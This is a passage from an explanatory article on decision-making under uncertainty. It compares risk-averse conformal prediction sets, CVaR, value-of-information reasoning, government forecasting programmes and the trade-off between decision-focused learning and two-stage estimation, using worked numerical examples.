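In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), the algorithm of Kiyani and colleagues, uses a model's estimates instead. It uses held-out cases to find the smallest weight on coverage at which the sets contain the truth often enough. It repeats this search for each possible outcome of the new case, and keeps the outcome if it falls within the set produced by that weight. The user then applies the max-min rule. The coverage guarantee holds however poor the estimates are, but better estimates allow higher guaranteed utilities.

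Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on chest X-rays with four possible labels: normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity. The possible actions were to do nothing, give antibiotics, quarantine the patient or order more tests. Best responses to a calibrated model had the highest average utility but meant doing nothing for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. With α at 0.02, RAC cut this to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. In a film recommendation task with α at 0.05, RAC reduced recommendations of films that users would rate 1 or 2 out of 5 by 75% and lowered average utility by 15%.

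The X-ray result depends heavily on the utilities, which Kiyani and colleagues drew up with AI assistance. For a patient with COVID-19, doing nothing loses 10 compared with the best action, and ordering tests loses 2. For a healthy patient, doing nothing loses 0 and ordering tests loses 6. With only these two conditions and two actions, doing nothing would be better on average until the probability of COVID-19 reached 43%. If doing nothing for a patient with COVID-19 lost 100 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to about 6%. Someone who finds the best responses reckless may therefore need different utilities rather than a different rule.

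### Disasters outside the set

The max-min rule is intended for cautious people, but it can be less cautious than maximizing expected utility because it ignores how bad the outcomes outside the set are. If the probability of melanoma is 0.04, the set can contain only "benign", in which case the doctor waits. The doctor would still wait if untreated melanoma had a utility of −1,000 instead of 0, although treating would then have the higher expected utility (60.8 versus 56).

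Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, derive a rule for users who know only the set and its coverage but care about expected loss. They consider every distribution that puts at least 1 − α of its probability on the set, and find the highest expected loss that each action could have. It equals

worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

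where the second term counts only if it is positive. The worst distribution puts probability 1 − α on the worst outcome inside the set and α on the worst one outside.

Each loss is the shortfall from a utility of 100. When the set contains only "benign", treating has a worst expected loss of 40. Waiting has a worst expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5 with the original utilities, so the doctor waits. If untreated melanoma has a utility of −1,000, the worst expected loss from waiting rises to 0.05 × 1,100 = 55, so the doctor treats.

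Wang and Dobriban also design sets for this rule, and they tested the sets and the rule together on the same X-rays. With the original losses, their method made fewer critical mistakes than RAC but had a slightly higher average loss. When they multiplied the losses from severe mistakes by ten, RAC's average loss rose sharply as α increased, while their method's stayed stable. Their method also almost eliminated critical mistakes, and its average loss nearly matched that of the best responses to a calibrated model. This last result supports the advocates of probabilities, because best responses did at least as well on average once the losses reflected the stakes.

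A user can also focus on bad outcomes while accounting for how bad they are. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) replaces value at risk with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result in the worst share α of cases. CVaR also avoids another defect the paper notes in value at risk, which can make pooling risks appear to increase the total risk. For example, two independent loans that each default with probability 0.04 both look safe at α = 0.05, but the chance that at least one defaults is nearly 0.08.

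The best policy for CVaR also corresponds to a prediction set, which contains the outcomes whose loss is below a threshold. The user chooses the action whose loss exceeds the threshold by the least on average, so the choice depends on the outcomes outside the set. Farzaneh and Simeone tested this on aiming a radio beam at a receiver whose estimated direction was off by 3 degrees to one side or the other. With α at 0.3, the value-at-risk policy aimed near the middle until the probability of one side reached 0.7 and then switched abruptly to that side, whereas the CVaR policy shifted gradually.

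In a more realistic simulation, the goal was to keep the average loss in the worst fifth of cases to 0.25 or less. RAC missed this target in 53.4% of 500 trials, and the CVaR method never missed it. RAC wasn't designed to meet this target, so the result mainly shows that limiting how often large losses occur doesn't limit their size.

### Which users each rule suits

The next table gives the melanoma probability above which the doctor would treat, with α at 0.05 and coverage holding for each patient.

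| Rule | Untreated melanoma worth 0 | Untreated melanoma worth −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 33% | 3.6% |
| Value at risk (max-min on the best set) | 5% | 5% |
| Wang and Dobriban's rule, knowing only the set | 5% | Treats at any risk |
| CVaR | 2% | 0.2% |

Expected utility suits someone who makes many similar decisions and can put a number on each outcome. Among 1,000 patients with a melanoma risk of 0.06, waiting yields a total utility of 94,000, and treating everyone yields 61,200. Waiting leaves 60 melanomas untreated, while treating everyone puts 940 people through an unnecessary procedure. A doctor who is appalled by the 60 untreated cases probably doesn't believe that untreated melanoma is only 100 points worse than a benign lesion left alone.

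Value at risk suits a user who must keep failures within a set rate and for whom one failure is about as bad as another, such as an engineer whose contract allows one delivery in 20 to fall below specification. It also helps when people agree that an outcome is unacceptable but not on how many points to subtract for it. They must still agree on α, and a small change in α can change the decision. In the lesion example, raising α from 0.05 to 0.07 makes the doctor wait when the risk is 0.06.

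CVaR is better for users whose failures range from minor to ruinous, but it requires probabilities and a scale for the losses. Wang and Dobriban's rule needs the scale but not the probabilities, and the table shows the drawback of working without them. When untreated melanoma is disastrous, the doctor treats every patient, because the doctor knows only that the probability of melanoma might be as high as 5%.

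### Guarantees for each action

A limit on the failure rate across all patients can be met even when one action fails often. Suppose surgeons operate on 10% of patients. If 32% of the operations and 2% of the other decisions turn out worse than promised, the overall failure rate is 5%. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the limit to hold separately for each action, among the cases in which the user takes it.

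Correct coverage is harder to achieve within groups defined by the action taken, because the sets themselves determine the actions. Zhu and colleagues give each action its own weight on coverage and adjust the weights together. The policies their sets produce always meet the requirement, but the best policy that meets it may not come from any prediction sets.

On the X-rays, with α at 0.05, their method was the only one tested that met the limit for every action. It recommended quarantine for 2.72% of patients, while RAC never did, and its guaranteed utility was slightly lower than RAC's. Its sets contained 3.37 of the four labels on average, compared with 3.25 for RAC. With either method, the sets rule out less than one label on average, so they give little information about what is wrong with the patient, and nearly all their value must come from the action attached to them.

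All these methods assume that the action doesn't affect the outcome. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) relaxes this assumption by building a separate set for each action, containing the outcomes that might follow from it. The user again picks the action with the best worst case.

### Shaping sets to the user's costs

Some users want a set they can work with rather than a recommended action. *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues, 2024) lets the user assign a loss to each possible set, then searches for sets with a low average loss and the required coverage.

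If each outcome in the set adds a fixed cost, such as the price of a test for that disease, the best method adds outcomes in order of probability divided by cost, highest first. Suppose diseases A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their tests cost 1, 3 and 1. The ratios are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, so C is added before B. The set of A and C has 70% coverage and costs 2, whereas the set of A and B has 80% coverage and costs 4. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues prove that this order minimises the average cost for a given coverage if the probabilities are right. If the probabilities are only estimates, held-out data can restore the coverage, but the average cost may no longer be the lowest possible.

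Other penalties depend on which outcomes appear together in a set. A dermatologist may prefer a set of related diseases because they call for similar follow-up. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues add outcomes one at a time, weighing each one's probability against the penalty for the enlarged set. For a photograph of a squamous cell carcinoma, the standard method gave nine diagnoses, some benign and some malignant, while theirs gave five, all from one family of malignant diseases. In some settings their methods reduced the penalty by 60–75%, though some of these penalties were assigned at random. A lower penalty doesn't guarantee a better action. When Kiyani and colleagues paired one of these methods with the max-min rule, the combination had lower guaranteed and average utilities than RAC.

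For continuous quantities, such as electricity prices over the next 24 hours, the prediction set is a region in a space with many dimensions. Planners have long used such regions in robust optimisation, where they choose the plan with the best worst case in the region. Many regions have 95% coverage, and they lead to different plans. An operator who intends to charge a battery at night and sell in the evening needs a region that extends as little as possible toward high night prices and low evening prices. The region can extend further toward low night prices and high evening prices without worsening the plan's worst case.

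Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Conformal Calibration for Optimization Under Uncertainty*, train a network to find a good shape for the prediction region, much as decision-focused learning trains a forecast. They split each batch of training cases in two and use one half to set the threshold that gives the region its coverage. For the other half, they solve the robust problem, measure the plan's loss under the true outcomes, and adjust the network to reduce it. The gradient passes through both the optimiser and the threshold. After training, they set the threshold again on fresh data, which gives the usual coverage guarantee.

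Earlier methods restricted the region to boxes or ellipsoids, but Yeh and colleagues let it take nearly any convex shape. Their method consistently did better than two-stage methods on energy storage and investment problems, even when the test data differed from the training data.

### What a set leaves undefined

Hullman and colleagues object that a prediction set doesn't show which of its members are more likely, so someone who wants the highest average utility has no defined best way to use it. Suppose three doctors receive the set of "benign" and "melanoma". One treats the outcomes as equally likely, expects a utility of 50 from waiting and 70 from treating, and treats. Another believes that only 2% of such lesions are melanomas, and waits. A third knows from past records that 20% of cases with this set were melanoma, expects 80 from waiting and 64 from treating, and also waits. With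 a calibrated probability of melanoma, all three would know which action has the higher expected utility.

They add that someone who already knew how the patient's features relate to the disease would learn nothing from the set. The set can therefore help only people with incomplete knowledge, and its value depends on what they know and how they use the set. In experiments, some people used sets to check a judgement they had already made, and others used them to narrow the options before looking closely.

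The case for prediction sets is good when users are risk-averse, because they can use the max-min rule to determine exactly what to do. Hullman and colleagues accept that this rule may be reasonable in some medical settings. Users who care about average losses can also get a definite answer from Wang and Dobriban's rule, but it protects against the worst distribution consistent with the set, which may be far from the true one. At a melanoma risk of 0.06, a doctor who follows this rule treats the patient and gives up 32.8 points of expected utility, the same as under the max-min rule.

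Defenders of prediction sets can also point out that 99 held-out cases are enough for a 95% coverage guarantee, far fewer than full calibration may need when there are many possible outcomes. But decision calibration narrows this gap. RAC also requires the user's utilities, and anyone who knows those could recommend an action directly. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether one forecast can serve many risk-averse users whose utilities are unknown, as calibrated probabilities do for users who maximise expected utility.

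Hullman and colleagues suggest that forecasters ask users for a minimum standard of usefulness, such as no more than two diagnoses per patient, and then find the highest coverage that standard allows. The usual approach is to fix coverage first, for example at 95%, and then make the sets as useful as possible.

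## The case for better questions before sharper answers

The four positions so far concern how best to answer a given question, such as what the chance of frost is or which diagnosis is right. Advocates of the fifth position think forecasting more often fails before that stage, because forecasters answer questions that no decision depends on. More accurate answers to those questions have no practical value.

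### The value of information

The value of information (VOI) is the expected gain in utility from learning something before deciding. If Z is the answer to a question, then

VOI(Z) = E[max over a of E[u(s, a) | Z]] − max over a of E[u(s, a)].

The first term is the expected utility of learning Z and then choosing the best action for that answer. The second is the expected utility of the best action on present knowledge. Leaving aside what it takes to get the answer, the difference is never negative, because the decision maker can ignore what they learn. It is zero when the same action is best whatever the answer.

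Suppose an aid agency must decide whether to ship food to a region where the chance of famine is 0.4. Shipping costs 30 million. If famine comes and the food isn't there, emergency relief costs 100 million. The agency's cost-loss ratio is 0.3, which is below the chance of famine, so it ships the food based on what it knows now.

The agency can commission a forecast of either whether the region's election will take place on time or whether the harvest will fail. Each event has a probability of 0.5. The chance of famine is 0.35 if the election takes place on time and 0.45 if it doesn't. The chance of famine is 0.8 if the harvest fails and zero if it doesn't.

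| Forecast | Brier score | Chance of famine after each answer | Value to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election, always right | 0 | 0.35 or 0.45 | 0 |
| Harvest, right 60% of the time | 0.24 | 0.32 or 0.48 | 0 |
| Harvest, right 70% of the time | 0.21 | 0.24 or 0.56 | 3 million |
| Harvest, right 80% of the time | 0.16 | 0.16 or 0.64 | 7 million |
| Harvest, always right | 0 | 0 or 0.8 | 15 million |

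A perfect election forecast is worthless to the agency because the agency would ship the food whoever was predicted to win. A harvest forecast that is right 80% of the time saves it 7 million on average, reducing the expected cost from 30 million to 23 million. The agency keeps the food at home after a forecast of a good harvest, at an expected cost of 16 million, and pays 30 million to ship it after a forecast of failure.

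Accuracy matters once the question is good. The harvest forecast has no value until it is right more than 62.5% of the time, and each percentage point above that is worth 400,000. The election question would also become useful if shipping cost 40 million, because the agency would then ship only when it expected a delay, and a perfect forecast would save it 2.5 million. An agency can apply the same test without arithmetic by writing down what it would do after each possible answer. If it would do the same thing in every case, it should ask a different question.

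### Forecasts in government

In *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, a former UK Treasury official who posts as JamesN argues that government forecasting fails this test. JamesN led the Treasury team that handled the economic and financial response to the war in Ukraine, and now directs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, which runs workshops for government teams. The essay appeared on 24 April 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a philanthropic movement that has funded much recent forecasting work.

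JamesN's main complaint is that forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of a question and far less time finding out what an organisation needs to know. Senior officials often don't know which risks to look at. People who build AI forecasting tools told JamesN that their users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities.

On this account, numbers help mainly by exposing disagreement. Two officials can both call an event "likely" and discover only when they write down percentages that their estimates are 40 points apart. For the aid agency, such a gap matters when the estimates fall on opposite sides of its threshold for shipping food. Officials who put the chance of famine at 0.2 and 0.6 would act differently, so they need to find out why they disagree, whereas officials at 0.5 and 0.9 would both ship the food.

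Probabilities may also never reach the decision-maker. JamesN expects that a minister's private office, or a senior official clearing the advice, would send back a raw percentage as too technical. JamesN therefore counts a better-reasoned memo as a success even if the final advice looks the same. By the value-of-information measure, however, a forecast that leaves a decision unchanged has no value for that decision, so the benefit would have to come from better options or from later decisions.

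The essay relies on its author's experience, and the author has an interest in the outcome because they struggled to find funding for the kind of training it recommends. Better evidence comes from the United States, where the intelligence agencies opened a classified prediction market in 2010. Employees traded points on world events, and the prices served as probabilities. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market attracted about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited it.

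Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about the reasons. Bureaucratic obstacles came up in 60% of the interviews, decision makers' lack of interest in 56%, and ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were in 48%. Tools that were hard to use came up in only 8%, as did opaque methods. One interviewee thought that the designers had tried to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Another said that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That may be right about most choices, but the aid agency's choice does depend on it, because the agency's threshold lies between the two.

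These interviews support only part of the case for better questions. Two of the bureaucratic obstacles were analysts' fear of a record of their mistakes and the lack of any office responsible for the forecasts. A well-chosen question would remove neither, though many interviewees thought a senior champion could remove them. The researchers found their interviewees largely through earlier forecasting projects, so the sample probably leans towards people who wanted the market to succeed.

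The market also may not have been more accurate than ordinary analysis. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and posted the same questions on the market. The reports stated their forecasts in words, so experienced analysts translated them into probabilities. The market was significantly more accurate than these translated forecasts. But a commentary, *Too soon to tell*, found that the same analysts' personal forecasts, each made alone, were as accurate as the market. Some of the officials who ignored the market may therefore have lost little.

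### Did governments close their forecasting platforms?

JamesN adds that funders "doubled down" on platforms even after the British and American governments had closed theirs. This is true of the American classified market, whose funding ran out in 2020, according to Samotin and colleagues. But the US government did not give up on the method. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) lists a successor, INFER, under the National Intelligence Council from 2021. INFER continues as the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

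The British claim, for which JamesN gives no date, is harder to confirm. It presumably refers to Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament for officials that began in April 2020. Its early questions included whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date and how far Arctic sea ice would retreat, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). Ciocca and colleagues judged it a success in 2022, and INFER (2023) announced a collaboration with it in February 2023, when it had about 2,000 forecasters. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) was looking for a company to supply a crowd-forecasting platform. Its notice is evidence that officials still wanted such forecasts, but doesn't show whether Cosmic Bazaar had closed or whether anything replaced it.

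The remark about funders was already out of date for one large donor. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, announced in February 2026 that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, which closed on 30 March. It still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other programmes.

### Replies from forecasters

A former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction-market site, went further than JamesN in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026). The forecaster says the movement has spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and complains that nobody can point to decisions that demonstrably improved as a result. The forecaster also argues that people should start with a problem and then look for a tool, but that forecasting's supporters started with the tool.

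The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), one of the largest recipients of this money, replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. According to the reply, FRI's work has influenced AI companies' safety policies and informed US national security officials, but most of the details are confidential. Its clearest public example is a tournament in which forecasters expected AI systems to reach the top scores on most existing tests within a few years. This forecast changed a decision by helping persuade Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better tests, though that doesn't establish that the change was worth the cost.

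FRI's chief executive concedes much of the criticism, including that it is still hard to fit forecasts to decision makers' needs, and proposes asking more conditional questions, such as how much a particular safeguard would reduce the risk of an AI-assisted cyberattack. An official choosing between safeguards can compare the answers, whereas a single probability of an attack may not favour any of them. Conditional forecasts are harder to check, because only the chosen policy produces an outcome. The chief executive also predicts that AI will soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. If so, officials could put their own questions to a forecaster at any time, and more of the remaining difficulty would be in knowing what to ask.

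Ciocca and colleagues agree that earlier American programmes often lacked a clear user, but they defend forecasts that aren't tied to a current decision. A sudden rise in the probability of a North Korean nuclear test can alert officials to a problem that nobody had planned for. A forecaster who answered only questions tied to current decisions would miss such warnings, which is a good reason to keep some standing questions, particularly for an official who doesn't know which risks to watch. The value of a warning still depends on whether the official could do something about it.

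When decisions are routine, users can supply the questions. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government, has invited departments to do this. It suggests questions whose answers could change a budget or a timetable, such as when an essential IT upgrade will really be working, how many people will sign up to a new scheme, and how many staff will leave a stretched team in the next six months.

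### Collecting data where the decision changes

The same reasoning applies to the data used to build a forecast. In Liu's two-route example, the feature x ranges from 0 to 8 and the better route changes at about x = 1. Liu recommends collecting data between 0 and 2 instead of evenly across the range, because the choice is already clear above 4.

If a modeller can collect 80 observations, sampling evenly puts only about 20 of them between 0 and 2. Taking all 80 in that range halves the standard error of the average cost there. It also helps when the model is misspecified. A straight line fitted to a larger even sample would still cross in the wrong place, but a line fitted only to nearby data has much less curvature to approximate.

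The value of information shows more exactly where to look. Suppose that at one value of x the two routes seem to cost the same, and that the estimated difference has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Learning the true difference would save an average of 0.08 a trip. At another value of x, where the estimated difference is 0.4 and the error is just as large, learning it would save less than 0.002, because the present choice is almost certainly right. Being close to the crossing isn't enough, because if the modeller already knows that the two routes cost the same to within 0.01, choosing the wrong one hardly matters.

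To sample in this way, the modeller needs a rough idea of where the crossing is, usually from a small, widely spread initial sample. The data also suit only one decision. If the cost of the fixed-price route rises from 1 to 3, the crossing moves, and the modeller may have few observations near the new one. In problems with many possible plans, the predictions that lead to the same plan form a cone, and Liu extends the advice to the boundaries between these cones.

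### Better prediction or more places

Sometimes the best use of money is neither a better forecast nor a better question. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, considers a planner who predicts how much each person would benefit from a scarce service, such as tutoring, and gives it to those with the highest predictions. The planner can pay for better predictions, perhaps by surveying people, or for more places. The prediction-access ratio compares the two:

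gain in welfare from a small increase in places ÷ gain in welfare from a small improvement in prediction.

If the benefits follow a linear model with normal distributions, the ratio is γ/α, where α is the share of people the programme can serve and γ is the correlation between predicted and actual benefits. The square of γ is the share of the variation in benefits that the predictor explains. If the programme has places for 5% of pupils and the predictor explains 9% of the variation, γ is 0.3 and the ratio is 0.3/0.05, or 6. Adding places is then the better investment unless it costs more than six times as much as an equal increase in γ.

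A school district with 10,000 pupils shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose the benefits of tutoring average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 marks, so the district gains only by choosing the right pupils. If z is the cut-off that leaves a share α of a standard normal distribution above it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there, the average gain per pupil in the district is

10 γ φ(z).

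With 500 places and γ = 0.3, the district gains about 3,090 marks. Adding 100 places gains another 480, whereas raising γ to 0.31 gains about 100. Adding the places therefore gains a little under five times as much. This ratio is somewhat lower than Perdomo's formula gives, because γ/α is most accurate in this case when places are extremely scarce. If tutoring raised marks by 5 on average, the extra 100 places would add about 980.

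Better prediction only changes which pupils get places, and most of the pupils whose allocation changes are near the cut-off and have similar expected benefits. When places are scarce, many pupils below the cut-off would also benefit substantially from one. Perdomo considers a predictor good enough when adding places is a cheaper way to increase welfare than improving the predictor.

The case for more places is usually stronger when the benefit is all or nothing, such as finding a job. In Perdomo's model of such outcomes, a predictor that explains 9% of the variation in an underlying score gives a ratio of about 26 at the same 5% capacity. Even when the predictor explains almost none of that variation, the ratio is close to 20.

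Several things can reverse the result. In the linear model, at equal prices, better prediction is worth more when γ is below α. With places for 5% of pupils, this requires a predictor that explains less than 0.25% of the variation, but this threshold rises as the programme grows. If the district could already tutor half its pupils and the average benefit were zero, the next place would go to someone with an expected benefit of zero, so only better prediction would help. New places may also be very expensive, for example when there are no more tutors to hire.

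Perdomo limits the argument to services that help most of the people who would receive them. An invasive medical examination can harm a healthy patient, so predictions are also valuable for identifying who should not have one. The formulas also assume that the planner can predict benefits, which is difficult in practice. More than half of US public schools predict which pupils are likely to drop out and use the results to allocate counselling. The pupils most at risk may not be the ones counselling would help most, and a school could not identify the latter just by predicting risk more accurately.

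## When does training on the decision beat accurate estimation?

The case for decision-focused learning assumes that the model is wrong. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the model is right and there is enough data, the two-stage method leads to better decisions than training on the decision. If the model is misspecified, training on the decision does better.

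They compare three ways of choosing an action from past observations:

- The two-stage method fits a distribution by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. It then finds the best action under that distribution.
- Integrated training, a form of decision-focused learning, picks the parameters whose best action would have cost least on the past data.
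- Sample-based optimisation uses no model. It picks the action that would have cost least on the past data.

Elmachtoub and colleagues measure regret against the best action given the true distribution, whereas decision loss, as defined earlier, compares the action with the best one in hindsight. By their measure, the newsvendor shop has zero regret if it orders 117 units, even though it will often have unsold stock.

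### When the model is right

Suppose the shop has the same costs as before and knows that demand is normal with a standard deviation of 20. The true mean is 100, but the shop must estimate it from n days of past demand. Under the two-stage method, the shop averages past demand and adds 17 units to get the 0.8 quantile of the fitted distribution. Under integrated training, it adjusts its estimate of the mean until the resulting order would have minimised total cost over those n days. That order is the 0.8 quantile of the past demands, so sample-based optimisation gives the same answer.

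Both orders approach 117 as the data accumulate, but the two-stage order varies less from sample to sample. Its variance is 400/n, while the integrated order, which is a sample quantile, has a variance of about 817/n. An order that misses 117 by e units adds about 0.07e² to the expected cost, so the average regret is about 28/n for the two-stage method and 57/n for integrated training. With 50 days of data, the average regrets are 0.56 and 1.14. Integrated training needs about twice as much data to reach the same regret.

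The extra cost is quadratic because the expected cost is flat at its minimum. In general, if θ₀ is the vector of true parameters and θ̂ the estimate,

regret ≈ ½ (θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ₀),

where the matrix H measures how sharply the expected cost curves around the minimum. H is the same for both methods, so only the errors in the parameters differ. By a classical result, the Cramér–Rao bound, maximum likelihood has the smallest possible variance in large samples. The two-stage method therefore has the smallest regret.

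The theorem covers the whole distribution of regret as well as its average. In large samples, regret is no more likely to exceed any given level under the two-stage method than under integrated training, and no more likely under integrated training than under sample-based optimisation (first-order stochastic dominance). This result requires the expected cost to change smoothly with the action and the parameters. The two-stage method also dominates integrated training when the best action depends on features such as the weather.

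Integrated training does better relative to sample-based optimisation when the model links several decisions. If average demand for product j is j times an unknown θ, integrated training can use sales of every product to set each order, while sample-based optimisation uses only that product's own sales. Sample-based optimisation also fails when features vary continuously, because an unrestricted rule can choose the perfect order for every past case and still be useless for a new one.

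### When the model is wrong

Suppose the shop wrongly assumes a standard deviation of 10. The two-stage method then leads it to order about 108 units, and its regret stays near 5.5 however much data it collects. Integrated training raises the estimated mean demand to about 108. That estimate is wrong, but it offsets the error in the spread, so the shop places the right order of about 117 units.

Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that when the model is misspecified, the regret of both model-based methods may settle above zero, but the regret of integrated training never settles higher than that of the two-stage method. The regret of sample-based optimisation still falls to zero.

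Their main simulation has five products, with average demands of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 and a standard deviation of 1. A unit of shortage costs 5 and a unit of excess costs 1. They gave all three methods 10 to 50 observations and repeated the experiment 50 times. With the right model, the two-stage method had the lowest regret at every sample size and sample-based optimisation had the highest. With the wrong model, which overstated the spread of demand for the first four products, the ranking reversed. Lowering θ reduces the excess orders for those four but makes the order for the fifth too small, so integrated training removed only part of the regret.

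The same reversal occurred when the five orders together could not exceed 40 units. It also occurred in 100 simulations of an investor dividing money between two assets, where the wrong model swapped the assets' standard deviations. In another test, as Elmachtoub and colleagues gradually moved the assumed spreads away from the true ones, the ranking also changed gradually.

The wrong models in the stock and portfolio tests fixed the spread at a false value, a fault that would often be easy to correct by estimating the spread from the data. If the shop estimates its standard deviation along with the mean, the regret of the two-stage method rises from 28/n to about 38/n, still well below 57/n, and the permanent regret of 5.5 disappears. Relaxing a doubtful assumption may therefore be better than changing the training method. These simulations can't show how often real models are badly wrong.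 A randomised comparison in maternal health provides more direct evidence on that question.

### Fitting a straight line to a curved cost

Covering a crop costs a grower 1 per night, and a frost of x degrees below zero destroys x² worth of crop if it is uncovered. The grower should therefore use the covers whenever x exceeds 1. Suppose all frosts between 0 and 12 degrees below zero are equally common, and the grower predicts the damage as a linear function of x.

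The least-squares line is 12x − 24. It reaches 1 at about x = 2.08, so the grower leaves the crop uncovered in frosts between 1 and 2.08 degrees. This raises the average cost per night by 0.133, which is 14% above the lowest possible average of 0.944.

Any rising line that reaches 1 at x = 1 has no regret, so training on the decision loss puts the switch between decisions in the right place. The most accurate of these lines has a slope of about 10.2 and a mean squared error of 170, compared with 115 for the least-squares line.

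The mistake in the least-squares fit depends heavily on nights when the decision is obvious. If frosts are spread evenly from 0 to a degrees, the fitted line is ax − a²/6, which reaches 1 at x = a/6 + 1/a.

| Hardest frost in the data (degrees) | Switch from least squares | Switch from decision loss | Extra cost per night from least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.009 |
| 6 | 1.17 | 1 | 0.005 |
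| 12 | 2.08 | 1 | 0.133 |
| 18 | 3.06 | 1 | 0.396 |

The crop obviously should be covered in 18 degrees of frost, but fitting the line to those nights makes it less accurate near the point where the grower needs it. A least-squares fit with an x² term would put the switch between covering and not covering at 1, whatever the range.

### Why decision loss can learn more slowly

If the damage did follow a straight line, the coldest nights would be valuable because they would help to establish the slope and hence the crossing. But the grower would cover the crop on those nights under any plausible line, so training on decision loss does little to use them to choose between lines. Liu describes this as a filtering of information that occurs when training converts predictions into plans and plans into costs. The filtering removes misleading data when the model is wrong, but it also removes useful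 data when the model is right.

Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) prove in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* that, in linear problems such as choosing a route, the regret of the two-stage method can shrink significantly faster than that of methods that optimise the decision directly. Their proof relies on a limit, in any particular problem, to how often the best plans are almost tied.

A rough calculation for the grower explains the difference. Suppose the expected damage is a straight line and the observed damage varies randomly around it. With n nights of data, least squares finds the crossing with an error roughly proportional to 1/√n. The grower acts wrongly only on nights between the true crossing and the estimated one. The share of such nights is proportional to the error, and so is the average loss on those nights. Regret is therefore proportional to the square of the error,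 and so to 1/n.

Now suppose the grower chooses the switch by comparing total costs on past nights. Putting it a distance d from the right place raises the average cost by about d². The wrong switch and the right one lead to different actions only on nights that fall between them. These nights make up a share of about d of the data, so the random error in the comparison is about √(d/n). The extra cost is detectable only when d² exceeds √(d/n), or equivalently when d exceeds n^(−1/3). The error in the switch therefore shrinks like n^(−1/3), and regret like n^(−2/3).

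To cut regret to a hundredth of its present level, the grower needs 100 times as much data with least squares and 1,000 times as much with decision loss. Training with decision loss compares better in the shop's problem, because the cost of an order changes smoothly with its size. Regret there falls like 1/n under both methods, and only the constant differs.

Hu and colleagues consider their result good news for practice because ordinary predictive models are easy to train and interpret. But the result depends on the model being right. In the earlier example with curved damage, more data would only settle the least-squares switch more firmly at 2.08.

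### Models that are nearly right

According to the 2023 theorems, with unlimited data the two-stage method does better if the model is exactly right, and integrated training does better if an error in the model, however small, affects the decision. In practice, models are usually wrong to some extent and data are limited, so *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) studies how the comparison changes with the degree of misspecification.

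The table illustrates this pattern with the shop's approximate average regret when the true standard deviation is 20 and the shop assumes 20, 19, 18 or 10. With integrated training, the shop places the same order whichever value it assumes.

| Days of data | Two-stage, assuming 20 | Assuming 19 | Assuming 18 | Assuming 10 | Integrated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 6.24 | 1.14 |
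| 200 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 5.69 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 5.55 | 0.06 |

The two-stage method does better until there are about 560 days of data if the shop assumes 19, but only until about 130 days if it assumes 18.

Elmachtoub and colleagues divide regret into a permanent part, a part that shrinks like 1/√n and a part that shrinks like 1/n, where n is the sample size. Integrated training does at least as well as two-stage training on the permanent part, because it seeks the parameters with the lowest expected cost. Expected cost is flat at those parameters, so small estimation errors have almost no effect and the 1/√n part vanishes. A misspecified two-stage model usually converges to parameters where expected cost isn't flat, and estimation errors there raise or lower regret in proportion to their size. These effects roughly cancel on average, so they don't appear in the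 table, but they make the regret from any one sample less predictable.

Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the two-stage method does better on the 1/n part of regret if the model is close enough to the truth, because maximum likelihood still gives more precise estimates. Very large regrets are then less likely under the two-stage method, apart from an error term that vanishes as the data grow. But with enough data, integrated training will almost always have less regret than the level that the two-stage method's regret approaches. Neither method is better at every level of regret, and for some intermediate levels the theory gives no general ranking.

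They conclude that the advantage of the two-stage method is fairly minor once the model is misspecified. The shop's figures are consistent with this. With 50 days of data, choosing integrated training when the model is right adds about 0.6 to an average cost of 256, while choosing the two-stage method when the assumed spread is half the true one adds about 5. A shop that can't check its model therefore has good reason to prefer integrated training, unless it has very little data.

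### When accurate averages mislead

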